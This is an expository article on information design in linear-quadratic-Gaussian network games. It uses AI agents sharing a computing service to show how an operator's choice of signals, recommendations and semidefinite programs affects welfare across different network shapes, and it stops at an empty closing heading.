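# Controlling what AI agents observe to steer their joint behaviour: information design in linear-quadratic network games and its limits

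## Agents that react to one another and a designer who controls what they see

Information design is the part of game theory that studies how to influence decision-makers by choosing what they know. The designer makes that choice but cannot change the decision-makers' goals or the actions available to them. Economists developed the theory for courts, markets and central banks. It also applies to AI agents that have different owners but share infrastructure, because the infrastructure's operator may control the agents' data feeds but not their goals.

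For example, two AI agents might send jobs to the same computing service, each deciding how much load to put on it. The value of running jobs there today is uncertain because the hardware may be fast or slow, and every job one agent adds makes the service less useful to the other. The operator can measure the value and must decide whether to tell both agents, one, or neither.

The value of the service is the state, written θ, which is the uncertain fact on which the agents' payoffs depend. A signal is what one agent learns from the designer before it acts, such as a dashboard reading. The information structure is the announced rule that connects the signals to the state. It fixes the joint probabilities of the state and all the agents' signals, which determine how accurate each reading is and how the errors in different agents' readings are related. One information structure is full disclosure,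 which shows both agents the exact value. Another is targeted disclosure, which shows agent 1 the exact value and agent 2 nothing. Under partial disclosure, an agent gets incomplete information about the value, such as the true figure plus a random error.

### Payoffs and best responses

Write a_i for one agent's load and a_j for the other's. Miyashita and Ui (2025), in *LQG Information Design*, study agents whose payoffs have this form:

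u_i = (θ + β a_j) a_i − a_i²/2

The bracket is the return on each unit of load, which depends on the state and on what the other agent does. The last term is a penalty that grows with the square of the load, so an agent does not increase its load without limit. The interaction strength, β, is negative in the example because each agent's load lowers the other's return.

An agent that has seen its signal does not know θ or a_j, but it has expectations about both. Write E_i for agent i's expectation given its signal. Its expected payoff is E_i[θ + β a_j] a_i − a_i²/2, and the slope of that expression in a_i is E_i[θ + β a_j] − a_i. The payoff peaks where the slope is zero:

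a_i = E_i[θ] + β E_i[a_j]

This is the agent's best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs. It is linear in the agent's expectations about the service and about the other agent's action. A designer can influence both expectations, and a signal that leaves an agent's estimate of θ unchanged can still change its action by changing what it expects its neighbour to do.

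When every agent best-responds to the others, given its own signal, their strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Under full disclosure, both agents know θ and choose the same load a in equilibrium, so a = θ + βa, which gives a = θ/(1 − β). With β = −1/2, each agent chooses a load of two thirds of θ, whereas an agent with the service to itself would choose θ.

When β is negative, an agent wants to do less if others do more, and economists call the actions strategic substitutes. Firms that sell into the same market are the textbook example, since each firm's output lowers the price the others receive. When β is positive, an agent wants to do more if others do more, and the actions are called strategic complements. Two agents' contributions to the same software project might be complements, if each agent's module makes the other's more useful.

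The formula extends to any number of agents. A table of numbers called an adjacency matrix, G, records who affects whom: the entry g_ij is 1 if agent j's action affects agent i's payoff, and 0 if it does not. The best response becomes

a_i = E_i[θ_i] + β Σ_j g_ij E_i[a_j]

where the sum runs over the agent's neighbours and the state may now differ from agent to agent. G describes an interaction network. It does not record who sees whose actions, which is a separate matter. Miyashita and Ui also require that β not be too large in size: it must stay below the inverse of the spectral radius of G, a measure of how strongly reactions can build up as they pass around the network. For the two agents that limit is 1. Beyond it, each round of reactions to reactions can be larger than the last.

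The state and the signals in these models follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution. The setting is usually called LQG, after its linear best responses, quadratic objectives and Gaussian uncertainty. With these restrictions and under mild conditions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which each agent's action is a linear function of its signal. Ui (2020), in *LQG Information Design*, an earlier paper with the same title, shows that many familiar models have this form, including competition between firms in quantities or prices, games on networks, and the "beauty contest" models that economists use for financial markets.

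### When more information makes a group worse off

When a single agent acts alone, the operator is right to tell it everything. Extra information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker who uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one source of data more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it makes attainable every result that the other does. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the general result that this holds exactly when the poorer signal is the richer one with noise added.

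The argument fails in a group because the other agents react. The two agents on the shared service illustrate this. In this example, β is −1/2, θ has a variance of one, and θ and the loads are measured as departures from their normal levels, so θ averages zero.

Suppose the operator tells only agent 1 the value. Agent 2, uninformed, stays at its normal load, so agent 1 sets its load to θ. Agent 1 earns 1/2 on average and agent 2 earns 0. If the operator also tells agent 2, both choose two thirds of θ and each earns 2/9. Agent 2 gains, but agent 1 loses more, so welfare, meaning the sum of the payoffs, drops from 1/2 to 4/9. At this value of β, welfare depends only on the total load and is highest when that total is θ. One informed agent produces this total, but two overshoot it by a third, overusing the service when it is good and underusing it when it is bad. For other values of β, the best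 signals are less obvious but can be computed.

Economists had studied the problem in other settings long before. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, describes identical people who own claims to corn, and the value of each claim depends on whether the harvest is good or bad. Someone who secretly learns the outcome can sell the claims that are about to become worthless, which in Hirshleifer's numerical example raises that person's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns the outcome at once, prices adjust, nobody trades, and expected utility stays at 9.54. When people's holdings differ, an announcement before the market opens can do harm, because it makes some people rich and others poor before they can insure each other. Risk-averse people would pay to prevent the announcement. This conclusion is weaker when people can use the forecast to change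 what they produce.

The case closest to the shared service is the beauty contest of Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*. A large population of agents try to match an unknown state, and each also tries to stay close to what the others do. The best response is

a_i = (1 − r) E_i[θ] + r E_i[average action]

where r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching the others. These are strategic complements. Each agent sees a private signal with its own independent error, and everyone sees the same public signal, which has an error too. Being close to the crowd is a contest in which one agent's gain is another's loss, so it drops out of the sum, and welfare depends only on how close the actions are to the state.

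Agents in this model give too much weight to the public signal because it helps them predict one another as well as estimate the state. Any error in it then moves the whole population in the same direction. A signal's precision is the inverse of its error variance. Morris and Shin show that a slightly more precise public signal lowers welfare whenever its precision is below (2r − 1)(1 − r) times that of the private signals, which can happen only if r exceeds 1/2. With r = 3/4 and private signals of precision 1, the average squared miss rises from 1 without a public signal to 1.33 with a public signal of precision 1/8. If the agents have no private signals, better public information always helps.

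It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the paper, Svensson (2006) pointed out that the factor (2r − 1)(1 − r) never exceeds 1/8, so greater public precision does harm only when the public signal is less than one-eighth as precise as a private one. If the two are equally precise, welfare is higher than with no public signal.

The result is best read as a proof that harm is possible, not as a general case for secrecy. It arises because complementarity makes actions more sensitive to public information, a tendency that Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, also found in a wider class of economies. Morris and Shin show that under strategic substitutes, agents instead overreact to their private signals, because each is trying not to do what the others are doing.

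### What the designer changes, and in what order

The operator of the shared service has tools other than information design. It could charge a fee of t per unit of load, which would subtract t·a_i from each agent's payoff and lower its best response by t at any given beliefs. It could also cap the load, which would forbid some actions. Information design changes only the expectations in the best response and leaves the payoff formula and the range of allowed loads as they were.

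Research on groups of AI agents has focused more on payoffs than on what the agents observe. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that combine several large language models, describes mechanism design, in which a designer adds rewards and penalties until cooperation is in each agent's own interest. It lists the modelling of information structures, when agents see only part of their environment, among the gaps in research. The economics of networks also has separate work on payoffs and on information. Miyashita and Ui contrast their information-design approach with earlier work that changes payoffs by raising or lowering particular agents' basic return on acting.

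The order of events matters a good deal in information design. Ui sets out the standard timeline, which for the shared service runs as follows:

1. The operator chooses an information structure, announces it to both agents and commits to it.
2. The state takes its value.
3. Each agent receives its signal, which the announced rule generates from the state.
4. The agents choose their loads and collect their payoffs.

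The operator picks the rule before it knows θ and cannot change it afterwards. This is a strong assumption, because an operator that has just seen a high value might prefer to report a low one to keep the load down, and an agent that suspected this would discount the report. Whether real operators can bind themselves to a rule is a separate problem. The operator must also announce the rule, because an agent that reads "high" on its dashboard can draw the right conclusion only if it knows how often the dashboard shows "high" when the value is low.

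### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics goes back to Roy Radner's work on teams in 1962. A team is a group whose members share one objective but have different information, and Radner showed that in the LQG case the best strategies are linear in what each member observes. Self-interested agents seem a long way from that. But Ui notes that when the interaction is symmetric, so that each agent affects the other equally, their best responses are identical to those of a team. For the two agents on the shared service, the team's objective would be

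θ(a_1 + a_2) + β a_1 a_2 − (a_1² + a_2²)/2

The middle term in the true sum of their payoffs is 2β a_1 a_2, because each agent's load lowers the other's payoff. The two selfish agents therefore behave like a perfectly cooperative team that counts only half of the harm its members do to each other, which is why full disclosure led them to overload the service.

Radner's team members took their information as given. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, did the most to turn information into something to choose. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, so without further evidence the judge acquits. But the prosecutor can commit to an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one three times in seven. Half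 of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, though only 30% are guilty, while knowing exactly how the investigation works. Kamenica (2019) stresses that the sender, here the prosecutor, has more power to commit than in other models of communication.

Only the judge acts on the evidence. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris treat this kind of persuasion as the special case with a single receiver. With several receivers, the designer must also consider what each infers about the others, and the number of conceivable signals is enormous. In papers from 2013 and 2016, Bergemann and Morris showed that it is enough to consider signals that are recommendations, such as "set your load to 0.4", provided that every agent does best by following its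 own. The 2013 paper worked this out for symmetric LQG games with a very large population. Ui, and then Miyashita and Ui, extended this to finite groups whose members can differ, and turned the search for the best recommendations into a calculation that a computer can do efficiently.

### What the theory takes for granted

Besides the linear-quadratic form of the game, the exact answers depend on assumptions that may well fail for real AI agents:

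- The designer knows the agents' payoffs, including β and the network G. An operator that mistakes how badly the agents get in each other's way may disclose too much or too little.
- The designer and all the agents start from the same probabilities for the state. This is the common prior.
- Each agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, works out what the others will do, and plays its best response.
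- The designer's signals are the agents' only news about the state. They do not test the service themselves, and they do not compare dashboards.
- The agents can trust the designer to follow the rule it announced, and the designer's objective is one worth pursuing.

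## Turning the choice of signals into a solvable optimisation problem

Even under all of these assumptions, the operator of the shared service could put almost anything on the two dashboards, such as exact figures, ranges, readings with random errors, or something different for each agent. Miyashita and Ui show that the operator only has to choose a small table of variances and covariances, rather than search through all of these options. A computer can find the best table efficiently.

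Covariance measures how much two quantities move together, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. As before, θ and the loads are measured as departures from their normal levels. Signals cannot shift the average loads in these games, so the operator can only influence how the loads vary around those averages.

### Replacing signals with recommendations

Bergemann and Morris showed that recommendations are enough. For any pair of dashboards, we can work out which load each agent would choose after each possible reading, then replace the reading with that load. Suppose agent 1 would choose a load of 0.4 after seeing either "fast hardware, busy neighbour" or "average hardware, idle neighbour". Now it sees only "0.4". It has less information than before, but 0.4 was its best choice in both cases, so it is still the best choice when the agent cannot tell them apart. The same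 is true for agent 2, so neither agent's behaviour changes.

Economists call an outcome that the agents reach by willingly following recommendations a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

### The obedience condition

An agent is willing to follow the recommendation a_i only if a_i is its best response:

a_i = E_i[θ_i] + β Σ_j g_ij E_i[a_j]

Here E_i is the agent's expectation when the recommendation is all it has seen. The equation must hold for every recommendation the agent might receive, which makes infinitely many conditions. Miyashita and Ui collapse them into one by multiplying both sides by a_i and averaging over all the recommendations. The agent knows a_i, so a_i can move inside the expectations, and the averages of the products are then covariances:

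Var(a_i) = Cov(a_i, θ_i) + β Σ_j g_ij Cov(a_i, a_j)

This is the obedience condition for each agent. Dividing it by Var(a_i) shows that when the recommended load is one unit higher, the agent's expected return on load must also be one unit higher. If the return rose by more than that, the agent would want to go above high recommendations and below low ones.

For example, the operator in the running example (β = −1/2, with θ now standard normal) wants the total load to equal θ. It might tell each agent to choose θ/2. But an agent told to choose 0.5 can work out that θ is 1 and that its neighbour has also been told 0.5. Its best response is then 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so it ignores the recommendation. The obedience condition fails because its left side is 1/4 and its right side is 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8.

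### Why normally distributed signals are enough

Because the obedience condition is an average, it could in principle hold for an agent that wants to exceed some recommendations and undercut others, as long as the two offset each other. Normal distributions rule this out. When two quantities are jointly normal, the best estimate of one is a fixed multiple of the other, so

E_i[θ_i] = a_i × Cov(a_i, θ_i) / Var(a_i)

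and the same holds for each neighbour's action. If we multiply the obedience condition by a_i/Var(a_i), we get back the original best response, for every recommendation at once.

Miyashita and Ui conclude that a table of variances and covariances is achievable exactly when every agent's obedience condition holds and the table is a valid covariance matrix, which means that no weighted sum of the actions and states has a negative variance. For instance, two loads cannot both track θ perfectly and yet be uncorrelated with each other. When both conditions hold, the designer can draw the recommendations from a joint normal distribution with those variances and covariances, and the agents will follow them.

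The designer therefore loses nothing by using only Gaussian signals. Any other scheme produces a table that passes both tests, and some Gaussian scheme produces the same table. Suppose the operator tosses a coin to decide which of the two agents learns θ, and tells the other nothing. Each agent's load is then θ half the time and zero otherwise, so it is far from normally distributed. But each load has a variance of 1/2 and a covariance of 1/2 with θ, and the two loads are uncorrelated. A pair of normally distributed signals, described below, gives the same numbers. Ui's 2020 paper had assumed Gaussian signals, so this result closed a gap.

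### The semidefinite program

If the designer's objective is quadratic, its expected value is a weighted sum of the entries in the table, plus a constant. Welfare is especially simple because each obedient agent's expected payoff is Var(a_i)/2. The agent's expected return on each unit of load equals its load, so its total return averages Var(a_i), and the penalty averages half of that. Useful information gives an agent reason to vary its load, and without any information it stays at its normal load and gains nothing.

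The whole problem is now:

- maximise ½ Σ_i Var(a_i)
- subject to Var(a_i) = Cov(a_i, θ_i) + β Σ_j g_ij Cov(a_i, a_j) for every agent i
- and subject to the table being a valid covariance matrix that contains the known variances and covariances of the states.

This is a semidefinite program. Like a linear program, it maximises a linear function under linear constraints, but its unknowns form a valid covariance matrix instead of a list of non-negative numbers. Ui points out that information design is an ordinary linear program when agents choose from a short list of actions, but that this program would have infinitely many variables if the range of actions were continuous. Using the covariance matrix avoids this problem. For two agents and one state, it leaves five unknowns and two obedience conditions.

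The designer can use the same method with other objectives, such as one that weights some agents' payoffs more than others or penalises swings in the total load. Sezer, Khazaei and Eksin (2021), in *Maximizing Social Welfare and Agreement via Information Design in Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Games*, use the same kind of program for a designer that wants the agents' actions to agree. The designer can also add linear constraints, as Ui shows. For example, an operator that had to treat both agents alike could require Var(a_1) = Var(a_2). The program takes β and G as known, though robust versions relax this assumption.

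### Solving the two-agent example

The running example is small enough to solve by hand. Write T for the total load, a_1 + a_2. Adding the two obedience conditions gives

Var(a_1) + Var(a_2) = Cov(T, θ) − Cov(a_1, a_2)

The variance of the total is Var(T) = Var(a_1) + Var(a_2) + 2 Cov(a_1, a_2). We can use this to eliminate Cov(a_1, a_2), and since θ has a variance of one, the result is

welfare = Cov(T, θ) − Var(T)/2 = 1/2 − Var(T − θ)/2

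So welfare cannot exceed 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only if the total load always equals θ. Under full disclosure, the total load overshoots θ by θ/3. This overshoot has a variance of 1/9, which reduces welfare to 4/9.

The operator can do better with opposite-noise signals, giving agent 1 the reading θ + ε and agent 2 the reading θ − ε, where ε is standard normal noise independent of θ. In equilibrium each agent plays half of its reading, so the noise cancels and their actions sum to exactly θ.

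We can check obedience by working out agent 1's best response. Half of the variance in its reading comes from θ and half from noise, so its best estimate of θ is half the reading. The covariance between the two readings is Var(θ) − Var(ε) = 0, so agent 1 expects a load of zero from agent 2 whatever its own reading. Its best response, its estimate of θ minus half of that expected load, is therefore half the reading. The same holds for agent 2. Each load has variance 1/2 and covariance 1/2 with θ, and the covariance between the loads is zero, so both sides of the obedience condition equal 1/2. Each agent earns 1/4, and welfare is 1/2.

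Telling only agent 1 the value does equally well, because the total is again θ. Agent 1's obedience condition reads 1 = 1 and agent 2's reads 0 = 0. But agent 1 then gets all of the welfare.

The table below compares these options with two others. The errors ε_1 and ε_2 are standard normal and independent of each other and of θ.

| What the agents see | Agent 1's load | Agent 2's load | Welfare |
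|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same noisy reading, θ + ε | (θ + ε)/3 | (θ + ε)/3 | 0.22 |
| Readings with independent errors | 0.4(θ + ε_1) | 0.4(θ + ε_2) | 0.32 |
| The exact value | 2θ/3 | 2θ/3 | 0.44 |
| Readings with opposite errors | (θ + ε)/2 | (θ − ε)/2 | 0.50 |
| The exact value for agent 1 only | θ | 0 | 0.50 |

Each agent's reading is equally accurate in all three noisy schemes, yet welfare ranges from 0.22 to 0.50. The difference comes entirely from how one agent's error relates to the other's. Independent errors leave the agents worse off than the exact value does, so adding noise is not enough to raise welfare. The best public signal here is full disclosure, so an operator that had to show both agents the same dashboard could not raise welfare above 4/9.

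There are many other optimal schemes. If the total equals θ, the obedience conditions require the two loads to be uncorrelated, so their variances must add up to one. The operator can split that variance in any proportion, from half each to all of it for one agent. The agents' payoffs split in the same proportion, so the operator needs a criterion other than efficiency to decide which agent should benefit.

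### Proving that no other signals do better

Larger problems rarely have a simple formula for welfare that makes the best total obvious. Miyashita and Ui instead use a second problem, called the dual, to find an upper bound on what the designer can achieve.

Give each agent i a number λ_i, called a multiplier, and add this term to the designer's objective:

λ_i × [Cov(a_i, θ_i) + β Σ_j g_ij Cov(a_i, a_j) − Var(a_i)]

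The bracket is zero whenever the agent is obedient, so the extra terms don't change the score of any achievable scheme. Without the obedience conditions, a controller who sees the state and sets every action directly could copy any obedient scheme, so its best score is at least as high as the designer's. Each choice of multipliers therefore gives an upper bound on the designer's best value, and the dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the lowest bound. Miyashita and Ui prove that this lowest bound always equals the designer's best value, a property called strong duality.

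In the two-agent example, setting both multipliers to 1 turns the objective into the average of θT − T²/2. The controller maximises this by choosing T = θ, which gives an average score of 1/2. The operator has signals that reach this bound, so those signals are optimal. Other multipliers are less useful. If both are 2, the bound is 4/5. If both are below 1, there is no bound, because the controller can raise its score without limit by pushing the two loads in opposite directions.

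The dual also leads to a test for any proposed Gaussian signals. They are optimal if and only if, for some multipliers that give a finite bound, the equilibrium actions and the states satisfy a particular set of linear equations. When the designer maximises welfare and every link in the network runs both ways, there is one equation for each agent:

(2λ_i − 1) a_i − β Σ_j g_ij (λ_i + λ_j) a_j = λ_i θ_i

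With β = −1/2 and both multipliers equal to 1, both agents' equations become a_1 + a_2 = θ. The opposite-noise signals satisfy this equation, and so does informing agent 1 alone. Full disclosure does not, since it gives a_1 + a_2 = 4θ/3. This is enough to rule it out as an optimum, because Miyashita and Ui show that multipliers that certify one optimum certify all of them.

The equations also show whether the best signals need noise. If the equations determine every action once the state is known, the signals cannot include noise. In the example, the equations fix only the total, so the noise ε can move load from one agent to the other without changing that total.

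### What the multipliers mean

The multiplier on agent i's obedience constraint measures how fast the designer's objective would rise if the designer could make the agent vary its load slightly more than is in its own interest. A negative multiplier means the designer would prefer the agent to vary its load less.

The size of the multiplier depends on how we write the objective. Half the sum of the variances equals welfare only when the agents are obedient, and using it as the objective adds 1 to every multiplier. If we instead write welfare as the sum of the payoffs, both multipliers in the example drop to zero. Requiring obedience does not reduce what the operator can achieve here, because even if it could set both loads itself, it would choose a total of θ and get 1/2.

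This is specific to β = −1/2. If β were +1/2, full disclosure would be optimal and each multiplier, on the plain-sum basis, would be 1. Each agent would ignore how its load benefits the other, so welfare would rise if both reacted more strongly to θ. If β were −1/5, full disclosure would again be optimal, but each multiplier would be −1/6. The agents would hinder each other slightly, so welfare would rise if both reacted a little less.

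The dual also has multipliers for the variances and covariances of the states, which the designer cannot change. The example has only one such multiplier, which equals 1/2. If the variance of θ rose by one, the best achievable welfare would rise by 1/2, because informed agents would have more variation to exploit.

### A method for more general games

*Information Design in Smooth Games* (Smolin and Yamashita, 2025) develops a related method that does not need quadratic payoffs or a normally distributed state. It mainly requires each agent's payoff to be smooth and concave in its own action, so that an action is a best response when the agent's expected marginal payoff is zero.

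In their dual problem, two fictitious players compete. One writes a contract that assigns a multiplier to each action each agent might take. The other is a controller like the one above, who sees the state and picks all the actions to maximise the designer's objective as adjusted by the contract. The contract writer tries to minimise the controller's expected score. Smolin and Yamashita prove that signals are optimal if they support an equilibrium whose pattern of actions is also the controller's best choice under some contract. Under mild conditions, such a contract always exists.

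In symmetric linear-quadratic games, Smolin and Yamashita find contracts in which the multiplier is a straight-line function of the action. Apart from a change of sign, the slope of that line plays the same role as Miyashita and Ui's λ_i. Smolin and Yamashita's method covers many more games, but someone has to guess the form of the contract, and their explicit solutions are for symmetric games. Miyashita and Ui's method requires linear best responses, but it handles irregular networks and a computer can carry out every step.

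Smolin and Yamashita's method also explains why some solutions do not depend on the probabilities of the state. The controller knows the state and chooses the best actions for each value separately, so it does not matter how likely each value is. One of their applications is the two-agent example in different units. Several investors put money into a project of uncertain quality, and each one's investment lowers the return for the others. Informing exactly one investor maximises total profit for any number of investors and any distribution of quality. The advantage over full disclosure grows with the number of investors. If quality averages zero in Smolin and Yamashita's units, full disclosure yields 89% of the best achievable profit with two investors and about 33% with ten.

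They also find that, with a finite number of agents, adding independent noise that could push the agents to any combination of actions is never optimal unless information makes no difference to the designer. This does not rule out the opposite-noise signals, because their noise cancels in the total.

### When the state is not normally distributed

Real states may well not be normally distributed. For instance, a computing service could have one typical speed when its hardware works properly and another when it does not.

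In such cases, the program still gives an upper bound on what the designer can get. The obedience condition relies only on the linear best response and averaging, and the formula for the objective requires only that the objective be quadratic, so every achievable table still satisfies the program's constraints. However, a table that satisfies the constraints may not correspond to any signals that the agents will obey.

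In the two-agent example, suppose θ is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its variance is still one, and the operator uses the opposite-noise signals. An agent that reads 3 is now almost certain that θ is +1. If its neighbour plays half its own reading, the agent's best response is a load of about 1.25, but the scheme needs it to choose 1.5, so the signals no longer work as intended. Telling agent 1 everything and agent 2 nothing still gives 1/2, since neither agent has to interpret a noisy reading.

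So the bound is attainable for these two agents even when θ is not normal. Miyashita and Ui say it is still an open question whether this holds for finite groups in general. Their *On the Pettis Integral Approach to Large Population Games* (2024) shows that it holds for a very large population of identical agents. The best policy there tells a certain fraction of the population the exact state and the rest nothing. The result needs a large population because the designer may have to fine-tune the fraction, and in a group of five, for example, it cannot inform exactly 2.4 agents. In Smolin and Yamashita's symmetric games with a shared state, rounding the ideal number up to the next whole agent causes a loss that disappears as the group grows.

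When the state is not normally distributed, an operator can use the bound from the program as a benchmark. If a simple scheme already gets close to this bound, a better one can add little.

### The cost of computing the answer

The number of unknown entries in the table grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. For n agents and m state variables, there are n(n + 2m + 1)/2 unknowns. A thousand agents that share one state variable would have 501,500 unknowns and 1,000 obedience conditions. Miyashita and Ui solved their numerical examples with CVXPY, a standard Python package for optimisation, but those examples have only four agents, so they provide little evidence about how much computation larger problems need.

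Symmetry can make the problem much smaller. Miyashita and Ui show that interchangeable agents can share a multiplier if the designer's objective and the distribution of the states are symmetric across them. When all the agents in a network are interchangeable, as on a ring, the dual becomes a search over a single number, however many agents there are.

Irregular networks have no such shortcut, and semidefinite programs can require a lot of computation. *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation* (2020) uses semidefinite programming to bound what a designer can achieve by informing drivers who choose between routes, but notes that computing the bound may be impractical for large road networks. Its routing games differ from the linear-quadratic games considered here, so the same difficulty may not arise.

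General-purpose solvers have improved a great deal since then. *cuHALLaR* (2025) reports that its solver, which runs on graphics processors, solved a problem with more than 8 million rows and columns in 142 seconds, to a relative precision of one part in 100,000. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes another solver, cuLoRADS, which has handled certain problems with 170 million rows and columns within minutes. The cuHALLaR tests included tasks such as filling in the missing entries of a large table, but not information design.

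Both solvers save time and memory by storing the large matrix as the product of a much thinner matrix and its transpose. This works well when a few independent sources of variation account for the whole matrix. In the two-agent example there are at most two, θ and ε. Sparse networks should help too, since each obedience condition involves only an agent and its neighbours. But the savings will be smaller if the best signals on a large irregular network need many independent sources of noise.

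## Which signals are best for which network

When the agents are interchangeable, the designer can find the best signals with a short formula instead of a solver, however many agents there are. Agents are interchangeable if we can relabel them so that any one takes any other's place and the pattern of links stays the same. This is true of a ring and of a complete network, where every agent affects every other, but not of a star, where one central agent is linked to all the rest.

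In this section, the designer maximises welfare. Until the part on private states, all the agents care about the same state θ, which has a variance of one.

### When to tell everyone everything

Miyashita and Ui prove that, for interchangeable agents, full disclosure is optimal exactly when

β ≥ −1/(d − 2μ)

where d is the number of neighbours each agent has and μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. To find an eigenvalue, give each agent a number, not all zero, and add up the numbers of its neighbours. If that sum is the same multiple of the agent's own number for every agent, the multiple is an eigenvalue. On a ring of four agents, the numbers 1, −1, 1, −1 give each agent a neighbour sum of −2 times its own number. No other pattern gives a lower multiple, so μ is −2. If the four agents are all linked to one another, nobody can be the opposite of everyone else, and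 the lowest multiple is −1. So μ measures how sharply neighbours can differ from one another.

Since μ is negative on any network with links, the threshold is also negative. Full disclosure is therefore optimal for all strategic complements and for weak strategic substitutes. In the running example, d is 1 and μ is −1, so the threshold is −1/3, and the two agents' β of −1/2 is below it.

Below the threshold, each agent should get a partial signal that removes this share of the variance of θ:

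(1/|β| + μ)/(d − μ)

For the running example the share is 1/2, which is what the opposite-noise signals achieve.

We can see where the threshold comes from by giving every agent a reading of θ plus an error of variance v. Write b for |β|d, the total strength of the competition an agent faces from its neighbours, and c for the average correlation between neighbours' errors. If β is negative, the best responses give each agent's load a variance of

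(1 + v) / (1 + b + v(1 + bc))²

Welfare is half the sum of these variances. Adding a little noise to exact readings raises welfare only if b(1 − 2c) is greater than 1. If all agents see the same error, c is 1 and noise never helps. If the errors are independent, c is 0 and noise helps only when b exceeds 1, which the limit on β rules out for these networks. This is why independent errors did worse than the exact value in the running example. To help, noise has to push neighbours in opposite directions, so that they crowd each other less. The lowest possible average correlation is μ/d, and substituting it for c gives Miyashita and Ui's threshold. Choosing the best v then gives their formula for the share.

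The proof also covers every other kind of signal, including signals that favour some agents over others. A designer gains nothing by favouring some agents when all of them are interchangeable, because any optimal table of variances and covariances can be averaged over every relabelling of the agents that preserves the network. The averaged table satisfies the same constraints, gives the same welfare, and treats all the agents alike.

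### Four agents on a complete network and on a ring

How much to disclose depends on both the pattern of links and how strongly the agents compete. The table compares two networks of four agents with the same total interaction, βd = −0.6.

| | Complete network | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours per agent, d | 3 | 2 |
| Interaction strength, β | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Smallest eigenvalue, μ | −1 | −2 |
| Lowest β at which full disclosure is optimal | −0.2 | −0.167 |
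| Share of variance each best signal removes | 1 | 1/3 |
| Welfare under full disclosure | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Best achievable welfare | 0.78 | 1.04 |

Under full disclosure, every agent in both groups chooses a load of 0.625θ. The complete network is exactly at its threshold, so the designer cannot improve on full disclosure there. On the ring, the designer can raise welfare by a third by telling each agent much less.

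The best signals on the ring give agents 1 and 3 the reading θ + ε and agents 2 and 4 the reading θ − ε, where ε has a variance of 2. Each agent chooses 5/12 of its reading. To check that this is a best response, suppose agent 1 reads 3. Its best estimate of θ is 1, because a third of the variance in its reading comes from θ. Its best estimate of ε is 2, so it expects both neighbours to read −1 and choose −5/12. Its best response is 1 + 0.3 × 10/12 = 1.25, which is 5/12 of 3. An agent with a high reading can therefore infer that the service is probably good and that its neighbours will probably hold back.

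This scheme works because the ring splits into two groups with no links inside either group. In graph theory, such a split is called a colouring. Each agent gets a colour, no two linked agents share one, and the smallest number of colours needed is the chromatic number. A ring of four agents needs two colours, so the designer can give +ε to one colour and −ε to the other. Four agents that are all linked need four colours. The designer can still make their errors sum to zero, but the average correlation between pairs of errors can't fall below −1/3, so noise does less to keep neighbours apart.

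Miyashita and Ui make the connection exact with the Hoffman bound, h = 1 − d/μ, which is never more than the chromatic number. In terms of h, full disclosure is optimal when

βd ≥ −(h − 1)/(h + 1)

The bound h is 2 for any two-colourable network, so the threshold for βd is −1/3. For a complete network, h equals the number of agents, so the threshold is −0.6 with four agents and about −0.9 with twenty. Two-colourable and complete networks are the two extremes among networks of interchangeable agents. At a given total interaction below the threshold, each agent's signal is also more informative when h is higher.

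The formula depends on the Hoffman bound, which can differ from the number of colours a network needs. A ring of five needs three colours, but its bound is about 2.24. Its threshold is −0.38, close to that of a ring of four.

The comparison between networks also depends on whether we measure competition per link or in total. With ten agents, the threshold for β is −1/11 on a complete network and about −1/6 on a ring, so full disclosure remains best under stronger competition per link on the ring. The complete network has the higher limit only when we compare total interaction, because each of its agents has nine neighbours instead of two.

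### The star network

It would be natural to conclude that the more strongly agents compete, the less each should know. The star is a counterexample. In Miyashita and Ui's numerical results for a star of four agents, full disclosure is best when competition is weak and again when it is strong, but not in between. Applying their optimality test to this star gives the approximate boundaries:

| Interaction strength β | Best signals |
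|---|---|
| Above −0.12 | Everyone learns θ |
| −0.28 to −0.12 | The three outer agents learn θ and the centre learns nothing |
| −0.41 to −0.28 | Noisy signals, with the same reading for all three outer agents |
| −0.58 to −0.41 | Everyone learns θ |

The last row stops at −0.58 because Miyashita and Ui's limit on β for this star is 1/√3.

The central agent competes with all three outer agents, which compete only with it. At β = −0.2, an informed centre interferes with all three. If the designer keeps the centre uninformed, each outer agent sets its load to θ and welfare is 1.5, compared with 1.34 under full disclosure.

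At β = −0.5, the centre's behaviour reverses. Under full disclosure, each outer agent chooses 2θ and the centre chooses −2θ. When the service is good, the centre expects so much load from its three neighbours that it cuts its own, which leads them to use the service even more. Welfare is 8, compared with 1.5 when the centre is uninformed.

Miyashita and Ui suggest that this contrarian behaviour is why full disclosure becomes optimal again, but they do not prove it. The boundaries fit their explanation only roughly. Under full disclosure, the centre moves against the state once β drops below −1/3, but full disclosure does not become optimal again until β falls to about −0.41.

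A real group of AI agents may well have a few hubs, such as a scheduling agent that every other agent deals with. No simple threshold is known for such networks, so the operator would have to solve the program for its own network. A rule of thumb from rings or complete networks could give the wrong answer.

### What the signals reveal together

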